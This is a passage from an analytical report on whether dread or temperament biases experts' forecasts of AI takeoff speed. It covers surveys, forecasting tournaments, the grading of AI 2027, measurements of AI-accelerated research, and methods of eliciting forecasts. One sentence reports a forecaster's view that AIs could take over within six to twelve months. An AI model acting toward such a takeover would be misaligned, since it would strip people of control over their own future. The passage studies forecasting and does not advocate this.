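Shared beliefs, as well as mood, may lead people who worry about AI to worry about other disasters. Someone who thinks modern civilization is fragile, because a few failed harvests would lead to war, should give higher odds to mass death from both volcanoes and AI. They may have learned this belief from friends. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

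If temperament explains the whole 14-fold gap over asteroids, and multiplies all of a person's estimates by the same amount, it would also account for a factor of 14 in the gap over AI. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's initial estimate of the risk from AI was 250 times the skeptics', so an 18-fold disagreement specific to AI would remain. This is only a rough guide, because the organizers chose participants who disagreed. Still, temperament could matter a good deal and leave much of the dispute about AI unexplained. It could also explain nothing about takeoff speed, since a person who thinks every disaster is twice as likely need not think that any of them would unfold twice as fast.

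### Fast and good, slow and bad

If dread by itself made takeoff seem fast, experts who expected the worst from AI would expect it to improve quickly, while hopeful experts would expect slow improvement.

In Field's survey of AI experts, about 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence "is too far away to be worth worrying about", and those who agreed tended to hold reassuring views on other questions. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 2.98 overall but only 1.86 among safety researchers. This pattern could reflect general optimism or pessimism, but some of the statement's correlation with other worries is built into its wording, because it concerns timelines and combines a date with an attitude. An expert who expected such AI in 2060 and was worried anyway would have to disagree with it.

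The two questions need separate answers. The table lists someone who holds each combination of views, based on the surveys and debates covered earlier. "Fast", "slow", "hopeful" and "fearful" are relative terms here.

| | More hopeful | More fearful |
|---|---|---|
| **Faster takeoff** | Attendees of general-intelligence conferences, surveyed by Müller and Bostrom | The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration |
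| **Slower takeoff** | Yann LeCun | The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, over the long run |

The concerned group fits the simple account, and so does LeCun, who expects gradual progress and thinks people overstate the danger.

The conference attendees fit this pattern less well. They expected the fastest takeoff of any group in their survey, yet they were mildly optimistic, rating an extremely good outcome slightly more likely than an extremely bad one. The heads of AI companies may be a clearer exception, if Kapoor and colleagues are right about how much these executives expect superintelligence to achieve.

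Some skeptics were more worried about AI than their name suggests. As a group, they expected centuries to pass between powerful AI and the displacement of humans, but gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years. Their figures for this century were lower, but some of them didn't find these reassuring. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one who wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. Some skeptics may thus have been as alarmed as people in the concerned camp, while expecting events to move far more slowly.

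These exceptions show that a person can expect a fast takeoff or fear disaster without doing both, but the two could still tend to go together. In a hypothetical group of 100 experts, 35 might be fearful and expect a fast takeoff, 35 might be hopeful and expect a slow one, and 15 might hold each of the other two combinations. Thirty of them would contradict the simple account, yet the correlation between fear and expected speed would be 0.4, which is larger than any of the personality effects above. To measure the tendency, researchers would need to count how many experts hold each combination of views and ask about fear separately from the odds of disaster.

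### A study that could separate the causes

An experiment that varied dread and the evidence independently could distinguish the three explanations for a link between dread and expected takeoff speed.

The researchers would recruit AI experts, superforecasters and, as the reader of the XPT announcement suggested, academics in unrelated fields willing to spend as much time on the task. Participants would first take a personality test, say how afraid of AI they are and describe their training, employer and social circle. They would then estimate when AI will reach human level and when it will go far beyond it. The interval between the two dates would measure takeoff speed.

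Each participant would then read a short account of real research results on r. Half would read about the estimates above 1, which imply that progress would accelerate, and half about the adjustment for scarce hardware that brings them below 1. Within each half, randomly chosen participants would read a dry version and the rest a frightening version with the same facts. Everyone would then report their fear and their two dates again, and afterward the researchers would show them the evidence the other half had read.

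| Explanation | Effect of the frightening version | Effect of evidence for a higher r | Link between fear and speed among people of similar background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings drive forecasts | More fear, and a different takeoff forecast | Faster forecast, with no necessary change in fear | Remains |
| Forecasts drive feelings | More fear, but the same forecast | Faster forecast and more fear | Remains |
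| Something else drives both | More fear, but the same forecast | Faster forecast, but the same fear | Weakens or disappears |

If the frightening version doesn't frighten participants, we can't conclude anything from its failure to change their forecasts. If feelings do drive forecasts, the frightening version should also change the forecasts of neurotic participants more, because they react more strongly to unpleasant things.

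The study would not need a very large sample, because each participant contributes to both comparisons, one of tone and one of evidence. If people's answers before and after reading correlate at 0.8, about 280 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations in either comparison. AI Impacts got nearly ten times as many researchers to answer its 2023 survey, though that survey took less effort to complete.

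A few extra questions would test the replies to Clancy. Participants could estimate the chances of rare disasters and rare pleasant events, with half answering in percentages and half in odds. If the link between worry about AI and worry about asteroids disappeared among those answering in odds, it probably came from how people use small numbers.

Reading one passage, however, can't reproduce the effect of years of work in a field, and most of the experts will have formed their views years earlier. A second study could start with graduate students in computer science and economics, before they choose jobs, and question them every year. Some would later join AI companies, others would go into safety research, and many would do neither. If the future safety researchers were already gloomier than their classmates about asteroids, Clancy would be right that pessimists seek out the subject. If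 they became gloomier only after they joined, they probably learned their pessimism from the work or from their colleagues.

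## Forecasting records on AI progress

If dread makes people exaggerate what AI will do, worried forecasters should have predicted more progress than occurred, and calmer ones should have been more accurate. Enough forecasts have now come due to check this for test scores, company revenue, milestones and the pace of research inside AI companies, but nobody can score a forecast of takeoff speed until a takeoff is over.

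### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. In the XPT, the 2022 tournament on long-term risks, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Their score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955. Domain experts gave it 8.6%, for a score of (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. If AI had not reached that level by then, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007.

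A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a median of 0.111 for superforecasters on two rounds of questions from ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

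A forecaster who believes an event has probability p but reports q adds (q − p)² to their expected Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who believes 10% but says 18% as a warning should therefore expect a score only 0.0064 worse. A researcher would need about 440 such questions with independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that habit from Brier scores. The score is even less useful for rare disasters, because when nothing happens, the scores for forecasts of 0.1% and 1% differ by less than 0.0001.

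### Optimists and pessimists in politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected the best-known record of expert forecasts over about two decades and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to give probabilities for events such as changes of government, then scored their answers.

Optimists and pessimists were about equally accurate, and political leanings and professional standing made little difference. The experts' style of reasoning did predict accuracy. Tetlock called experts who explained most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and readily doubted their own conclusions "foxes". Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field. Simple rules that extended past trends beat most of the experts.

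A takeoff forecast is usually a long-range forecast by someone working in the field, and it often depends on one big idea, either that AI will improve AI in a loop or that people and institutions always set the pace. Tetlock's results are a reason to distrust either kind of forecast when it considers nothing else. They also suggest that whether an AI researcher is gloomy or cheerful is little help in predicting how accurate their forecasts will be, though Tetlock studied political experts, who weren't forecasting anything like an intelligence explosion.

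### The XPT's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some resolving within a few years and others not until 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group of forecasters assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

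| Achievement | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts were also more worried. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, AI experts in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. If dread had made the experts exaggerate AI progress, their forecasts on these four questions should have been too high. Dread could still have raised their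 estimates, but only if another error, such as treating exponential growth as linear, lowered them by more.

These results favor people who expected rapid progress toward human-level AI. They are evidence about takeoff speed only if whatever the superforecasters got wrong would also lead them to misjudge what happens after AI reaches that level.

### How much four surprises prove

The ratios in the table are likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly a result favors one view over another. The MATH result was 2.3 times as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters', so it should multiply the odds that the experts have the better picture of AI progress by 2.3. If the four results were independent, a reader could multiply the ratios:

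2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

The evidence would then favor the experts by about 65 to 1.

But the results weren't independent. The same advances in language models raised all four, so anyone who underestimated those advances would have been wrong four times for one reason. If the results reflect the single fact that AI improved faster than expected, they favor the experts by only between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The true figure is between these extremes, and probably much closer to the lower one.

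The choice of ratio can change what a reader concludes. Suppose a reader initially thought the superforecasters were ten times as likely as the experts to have the better picture. The probability that the experts have the better picture would then be 87% with a ratio of 65 (odds of 65 to 10), but 23% with a ratio of 3 (odds of 3 to 10). A reader who likes the experts' conclusion could easily treat the four results as separate confirmations, while one who dislikes it could dismiss them as a single piece of luck.

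### Equal accuracy overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This favors gradual takeoff a little, because it suggests that forecasters who depart from the trend usually do worse. But many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on these. A rule that extends a trend also can't predict a break in it, and much of the disagreement among experts is about whether a break is coming.

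The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether accurate forecasters held distinctive views about long-term risk, and found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. However, the tournament was small. Even with all 169 participants, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least about 0.21. The result doesn't support the idea that people who are more worried about these risks are generally worse forecasters, or better ones.

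### Hydrogen, carbon capture and faith in technology

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected more progress than occurred.

| Measure in 2024 | Domain experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

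In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. General optimism about technology fits this pattern better than dread does, because few people dread cheap hydrogen, and optimism would raise expectations for both welcome and frightening inventions.

Different experts answered in each field, which complicates the comparison. The AI specialists may not have been especially optimistic about carbon capture, and the climate specialists may have expected little of AI. Perhaps people tend to enter fields they expect to advance. Climate experts may also have hoped for cheap hydrogen because they fear warming. Wishful thinking would then have raised their forecasts, while something else raised the AI experts' forecasts.

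The superforecasters offer a better test because they were generalists and many presumably answered questions in both fields. If those who expected the fastest AI progress also expected the cheapest hydrogen, general optimism about technology would likely explain both forecasts. If they instead gave higher odds to volcanic disasters, as the XPT participants most worried about AI did, general pessimism would be the more likely explanation.

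General optimism would explain the gap between the groups, but not why both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in hydrogen. One possible reason is that software can improve without new factories, while hydrogen and carbon capture depend on expensive plants. That would fit the view of Kapoor and colleagues that the physical and social world changes more slowly than AI capability.

### A worried crowd predicts 2025

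A later survey tested people who were much more worried about AI than the superforecasters were. The AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

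| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
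| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, although OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting scores, including FrontierMath's to 24%, so forecasters who answered late had less progress left to predict. Like the XPT groups, these forecasters mostly underestimated AI when they were wrong. Their clearest error was on revenue, which was almost twice their median forecast.

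They also underestimated a danger when forecasting whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks its models pose. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the score for answering 50% every time. Three questions can't show much about anyone's skill, but if fear had inflated the forecasts, the weapons question would probably not have received the lowest odds.

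The forecasters overestimated how many other people would worry. Some who gave high forecasts expected job losses and safety concerns to alarm the public. People often assume that others share their feelings, so emotion may have distorted a forecast about society while having little effect on forecasts about the technology.

Members of this group who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people with long timelines can still expect fast benchmark progress. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing everything people do. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, trusts them more. Both could predict the same scores and so be equally accurate.

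### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is among the few detailed public forecasts of a fast takeoff. In the scenario, a leading company fully automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first months with events. The group divided actual progress on each measure by predicted progress, averaged the results within categories such as computing power and revenue, and then combined the categories. By this method, AI was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gives a higher figure, 75%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, while SWE-bench scores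 reached 74.5% in mid-2025 against a forecast of 85%.

The group then estimated that if everything continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group estimated that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, expected this step to take about one year, and Lifland expected about two. These are forecasts of takeoff speed, but the grades don't test them. Applying the 65% pace to takeoff assumes that slow progress toward automated coding means an equally slow takeoff.

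In the model from the start of this report, that assumption matters less than the choice of r. Multiplying the length of the whole takeoff by 1/0.65 would lengthen ten doublings from 3.1 years to 4.8 if r is 1.2, and from 12.3 years to 18.9 if r is 0.8. The choice of r changes the answer by a factor of about four, and the grades contain no information about r.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Its estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research lagged well behind the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. The scenario's biggest error was predicting much more public attention to AI than there was. The worried respondents in the AI Digest survey had made the same mistake.

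The group graded its own work, so readers might suspect it was generous. But it has moved its dates in both directions. Its members lengthened their timelines during 2025, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then shortened them. Kokotajlo's median date for automating coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. People whose forecasts only expressed dread would have been slower to accept the reassuring news of 2025.

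Another forecast of dramatic progress has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay, the source of the vivid passage in Field's experiment on experts. It rates three as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. An emotionally powerful forecast can evidently contain accurate claims, but these grades are one person's judgment, and the deadline for the most important prediction, human-level AI by 2027, hasn't passed.

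### Measurements of faster research

Late in 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators began to publish measurements of research itself, which are closer to takeoff speed than any benchmark.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though they also had more computing power. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

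OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, measured how often agents finished tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

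Although the rapid rise favors a fast takeoff, the unevenness favors a slower one. As OpenAI notes, the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time. If AI made half of all research work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research would go twice as fast and then stop accelerating. Automating 90% would make it ten times as fast. The speedup therefore depends heavily on the final few percent, and the success rates don't show how hard those will be to automate.

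METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. On a combined index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

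This is the strongest evidence so far for a fast takeoff, since it suggests that using AI to improve AI is already having a large effect. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, where Kapoor and colleagues already expected AI to do well. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust the summary, and their feelings about the company could easily affect that decision.

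Combined growth can also appear to accelerate because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of the total. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts at 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts at 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it follows a single company.

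### How forecasters responded to the measurements

METR's findings surprised even people who expected a fast takeoff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the findings imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's own model. The measure that had lagged furthest behind the scenario in August was now ahead of it. Either AI's contribution to research changed very quickly or the earlier estimates of it were poor.

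That update's co-authors all now expect AI to be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who devised the economic test for slow takeoff, now thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz adds that many skeptics remain.

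These revisions could have helped show whether feelings or forecasts change first, but the forecasters published only their new dates and their reasons, with no measure of how afraid they were before or after. Several of them called for a pause in development. Their new forecasts may have alarmed them, or alarming news may have led them to read an uncertain estimate in the most frightening way.

### Why accurate benchmark forecasts don't settle takeoff

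Forecasters who disagree about takeoff speed can still predict similar benchmark scores for next year. Suppose AI has just taken over all research on AI software and the first doubling of capability takes six months. The next doubling takes 5.3 months if r is 1.2 and 7.1 months if r is 0.8. After a year, capability would have grown about 4.4-fold in the first case and 3.6-fold in the second. Benchmarks are too imprecise to distinguish these growth rates reliably, although ten doublings would take about four times as long in the second case. Before AI takes over the research, r has even less effect on scores.

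Benchmarks also mostly consist of tidy tasks. RE-Bench was designed to track the automation of AI research, and the AI Digest forecasters predicted its results almost exactly. But its problems give quick, clear feedback, while real AI research involves many projects at once and millions of lines of code. An accurate forecast of RE-Bench scores doesn't show whether AI can choose a good research question. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

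### Questions that will have answers by 2030

The next large group of XPT questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by nine to one, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2030, this question will provide very little evidence about which group was right.

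Other XPT questions cover American spending on computer research, the share of the US economy made up of software and information services, and the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work. The answers could show whether AI is transforming the economy before superhuman systems arrive, as Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires. The 2030 results will also show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold distinctive views on long-term risk.

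The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is building a longer record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts and the public, with many questions about 2027, 2030 or 2040. Bazir reports in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* that experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2030, and a 60% chance that it would do so by 2040.

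Bazir also reports that disagreement among the experts accounts for 51% of the variance in the panel's forecasts. The rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty and would remain even if they all agreed on a central estimate.

The 2027 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues can be checked sooner than any of these, and what they predict is much closer to takeoff. But they apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. If governments or companies do slow it, as the forecasters urge, the absence of the predicted systems at the end of 2027 would not show whether the forecasts were wrong.

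## Elicitation methods that limit the influence of feeling

Elicitation is the procedure for getting a judgment from an expert. No procedure can supply the missing evidence about takeoff speed, but a good one might keep fear or hope from changing the answer, or at least reveal when they do. Some methods try to change the feeling, some change the question, and others change how forecasters are trained and scored and how their views are combined. The table shows what researchers have tested each method on. None of the tests described below used forecasts of takeoff speed.

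| Method | Acts on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the source of a feeling | Feeling | Emotional bias |
| Having to justify an answer | Feeling | Emotional bias |
| Rating risk and benefit separately | Question | Emotional bias, indirectly |
| Asking about speed before outcome | Question | Not tested |
| Splitting speed into parts | Question | Accuracy, in other subjects |
| Using both fixed dates and fixed probabilities | Question | Effect on answers, but not emotional bias |
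| Asking separately for evidence for and against | Question | Not tested |
| Forecasting training | Forecaster | Accuracy |
| Cooke's weighting by past performance | Combined forecast | Accuracy |
| Delphi and IDEA group procedures | Combined forecast | Accuracy |
| Reciprocal scoring | Forecaster's incentives | Accuracy, on short-range questions |

### Tracing a feeling to its source

People who feel low tend to judge things more harshly, but they may stop doing so once they know why they feel low. In *Mood as Information* (2003), Schwarz and Clore revisit two experiments on this idea that they published in 1983. In the first, students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail. Some had heard that the room made people tense and depressed, others had heard that it made people elated, and the rest had heard nothing about its effects.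 They then rated how satisfied they were with their lives.

Sadness lowered students' ratings less when they could attribute it to the room, and more when they thought the room should have cheered them up. What they were told about the room made no such difference to happy students' ratings, perhaps because people look for an explanation of their mood only when it is bad.

In the second experiment, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town phoned students on sunny and rainy days. Students were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but not if the interviewer had first asked about the weather. Researchers have since disputed whether rain makes people less satisfied. According to the blog Data Colada, Schwarz objected that the later studies did not measure mood, while the 1983 study was about people mistaking the source of their mood.

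In *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, Yip and Côté tested the same remedy on anxiety. Anxiety whose cause had nothing to do with the decision made people take fewer risks, mainly if they were poor at identifying the cause of their emotions. The difference between people who were good and poor at this disappeared when the researchers told participants where their anxiety came from.

Prompting forecasters to blame their anxiety on an irrelevant source may be least helpful for those most likely to let anxiety affect their forecasts. In *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk* (1998), Gasper and Clore found that this lowered the risk estimates of people who were usually calm, but not of people who were usually anxious. The anxious group seem to take anxiety as a normal and informative response. However, the method lowered both groups' estimates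 when the researchers led participants to assume that they should base their judgments on facts, not feelings. A survey of AI experts could easily include such an instruction.

All these experiments dealt with incidental affect. Identifying a feeling's source will probably help less with dread of AI itself, because it helps when the source turns out to be irrelevant. An AI researcher who traces their unease to a bad night's sleep has a reason to ignore it, but one who traces it to the prospect of machines improving themselves beyond anyone's control may trust it more, because the feeling is about the thing they are judging. Schwarz and Clore similarly distinguish moods from emotions such as anger. People easily mistake a mood for a reaction to whatever is in front of them because it usually has no obvious source, whereas an angry person generally knows what they are angry about.

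Tracing a feeling to the wrong source can also remove useful information. The sad students had been describing real events in their lives, which are some evidence of how well those lives were going. They gave their sadness less weight because of an invented story about a room. Similarly, an engineer persuaded that too much coffee had caused their worry might ignore a sound intuition about an AI system.

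*Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) reviews other ways to weaken an emotion's influence. In one experiment, anger affected people's decisions immediately but not ten minutes later. Delay is unlikely to help someone who works on AI every day and has been afraid of it for years. Trying to suppress a feeling often makes it stronger. Learning to think differently about its cause works better. Israelis who practiced this were more supportive of conciliatory policies toward Palestinians five months later, though the study did not measure forecasts.

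Offering people real money for good decisions did not stop unrelated emotions from affecting their choices. A direct warning also failed in an experiment on disgust, which made people want to get rid of their possessions even after researchers had told them to guard against this. Telling a panel of AI experts not to let fear affect their forecasts is therefore unlikely to be enough.

### Having to explain an answer

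In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) showed people either a video that made them angry or a neutral one. In what seemed to be a separate study, the same people then read about fictional lawsuits and decided how responsible the defendants were and how much to punish them. Anger led participants to use fewer of the facts and to punish more severely. Participants who expected to justify their decisions used more of the facts, and anger affected them less. The result held across four cases that differed in how much harm the defendant had caused and whether it was deliberate.

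*Emotion and Decision Making* adds that the participants who had to justify themselves were just as angry as the others. This makes the method promising for AI forecasts, because it would not have to reduce a researcher's dread. Someone preparing to explain a forecast of a two-year takeoff needs reasons other than fear that a critic would accept. But the anger in this experiment came from an unrelated video, so it is unclear how well the method would work when experts fear the thing they are judging. A frightened expert who knows the field well may also find reasons that a critic would accept for almost any forecast.

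The audience matters too. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested a model in which people who know their audience's views, and have not already committed themselves, take the easy option of saying what the audience finds acceptable. On this model, a safety researcher who has to justify a forecast to other safety researchers, or an economist to other economists, would have a reason to conform instead of thinking harder. Many AI experts have already taken public positions, and may use the justification to defend them.

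A survey could reduce both problems by telling experts before they answer that reviewers with a range of views will read their reasoning, labeled with a code number instead of a name. Experts would have to explain themselves without knowing whom to please, and nobody could hold their answers against them later.

### Rating risk and benefit apart

Asking for two judgments separately might keep a single feeling from influencing both. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) tried this in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* with 602 Swedish adults aged 19 to 35. One group rated how risky 64 activities were, another rated how beneficial they were, and a third rated both. Across the activities, the correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.85 when the same people rated both and −0.86 when different people rated each.

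Separating the questions therefore made no difference, but the link may not come from feelings. In a follow-up with 41 students, taking ecstasy scored 6.28 out of 7 for risk and 1.65 for benefit, while drinking water scored 1.67 and 6.04. A person with no feelings about either would probably give similar ratings. The correlation also depended heavily on which activities were rated. In the main study, it was −0.92 for health activities but only −0.35 for recreation, which included chess and television. The choice of activities may also be why the 1978 and 2013 studies of 30 hazards found no significant link. Those studies used separate groups of raters too, so the separation can't be the whole explanation.

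*Is Reliance on the Affect Heuristic Associated With Age?* (2022) likewise concludes that people's use of such shortcuts depends on the context or the material. Skagerlund and colleagues changed only whether people rated risk and benefit together, so their result doesn't show that the link would hold under other changes, such as more time to think.

The researchers also looked for people who depend less on feeling. The follow-up included a short test with questions like this: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Many people think of ten cents first, but the answer is five. Students who resisted such tempting answers showed a weaker link between risk and benefit, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence (a correlation of 0.32). This is weak evidence because there were only 41 students. The test would also be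 awkward in a takeoff survey, because one of its three questions is about a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day. A good score might reflect skill with exponential growth instead of resistance to feeling.

### Asking about speed in measurable parts

People who are asked for the odds of extinction and then for the speed of takeoff may make their second answer fit the first. Asking about speed first avoids this, and waiting a week before asking about outcomes would separate the two answers further. These precautions are easy to take, but their effect on AI experts is unknown. Experts who think about catastrophe every day will also have it in mind when they answer the first question, even if that question is about speed.

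Splitting a hard question into easier ones, which researchers call decomposition, can make it clearer where experts disagree. In the simple model of an intelligence explosion, takeoff speed depends on the length of the first doubling of capability after AI takes over AI research (d), how long each later doubling takes relative to the one before (q), and how many doublings separate human-level AI from AI far beyond it (N). The total is

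d × (1 − q^N) / (1 − q).

Suppose an expert expects the first doubling to take six months, each later one to take 11% less time than the one before, and ten doublings to be enough. These answers imply a takeoff of about 3.1 years. If the expert had earlier said "one year", the interviewer could point out the mismatch and ask which answer to change. If a second expert gave the same first two answers but thought five doublings would be enough, those answers would imply about two years, and the two experts would know to argue about the number of doublings.

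Each part is closer to being measurable than the whole. OpenAI and METR already measure pieces of the first part, such as the share of research tasks that agents finish alone. But N has no agreed measure, and an expert may have no better basis for estimating it than for guessing the length of takeoff.

Decomposition can also magnify a bias that affects every part. If fear reduced d and q by a tenth each and N from ten to nine, the implied takeoff would fall from 3.1 years to just under two. That is a drop of more than a third, even though an expert might consider each change too small to matter. Researchers have tested decomposition mostly on factual quantities that people can look up. It seems to help most with very large, unfamiliar numbers, and it can make other estimates worse.

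The format of the question also matters, since surveys of AI researchers got much later dates when they gave years and asked for probabilities than when they gave probabilities and asked for years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate for takeoff. Giving each format to a random half of the participants at least shows how much the format changes the answers, and keeps anyone from mistaking that change for an effect of fear.

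### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

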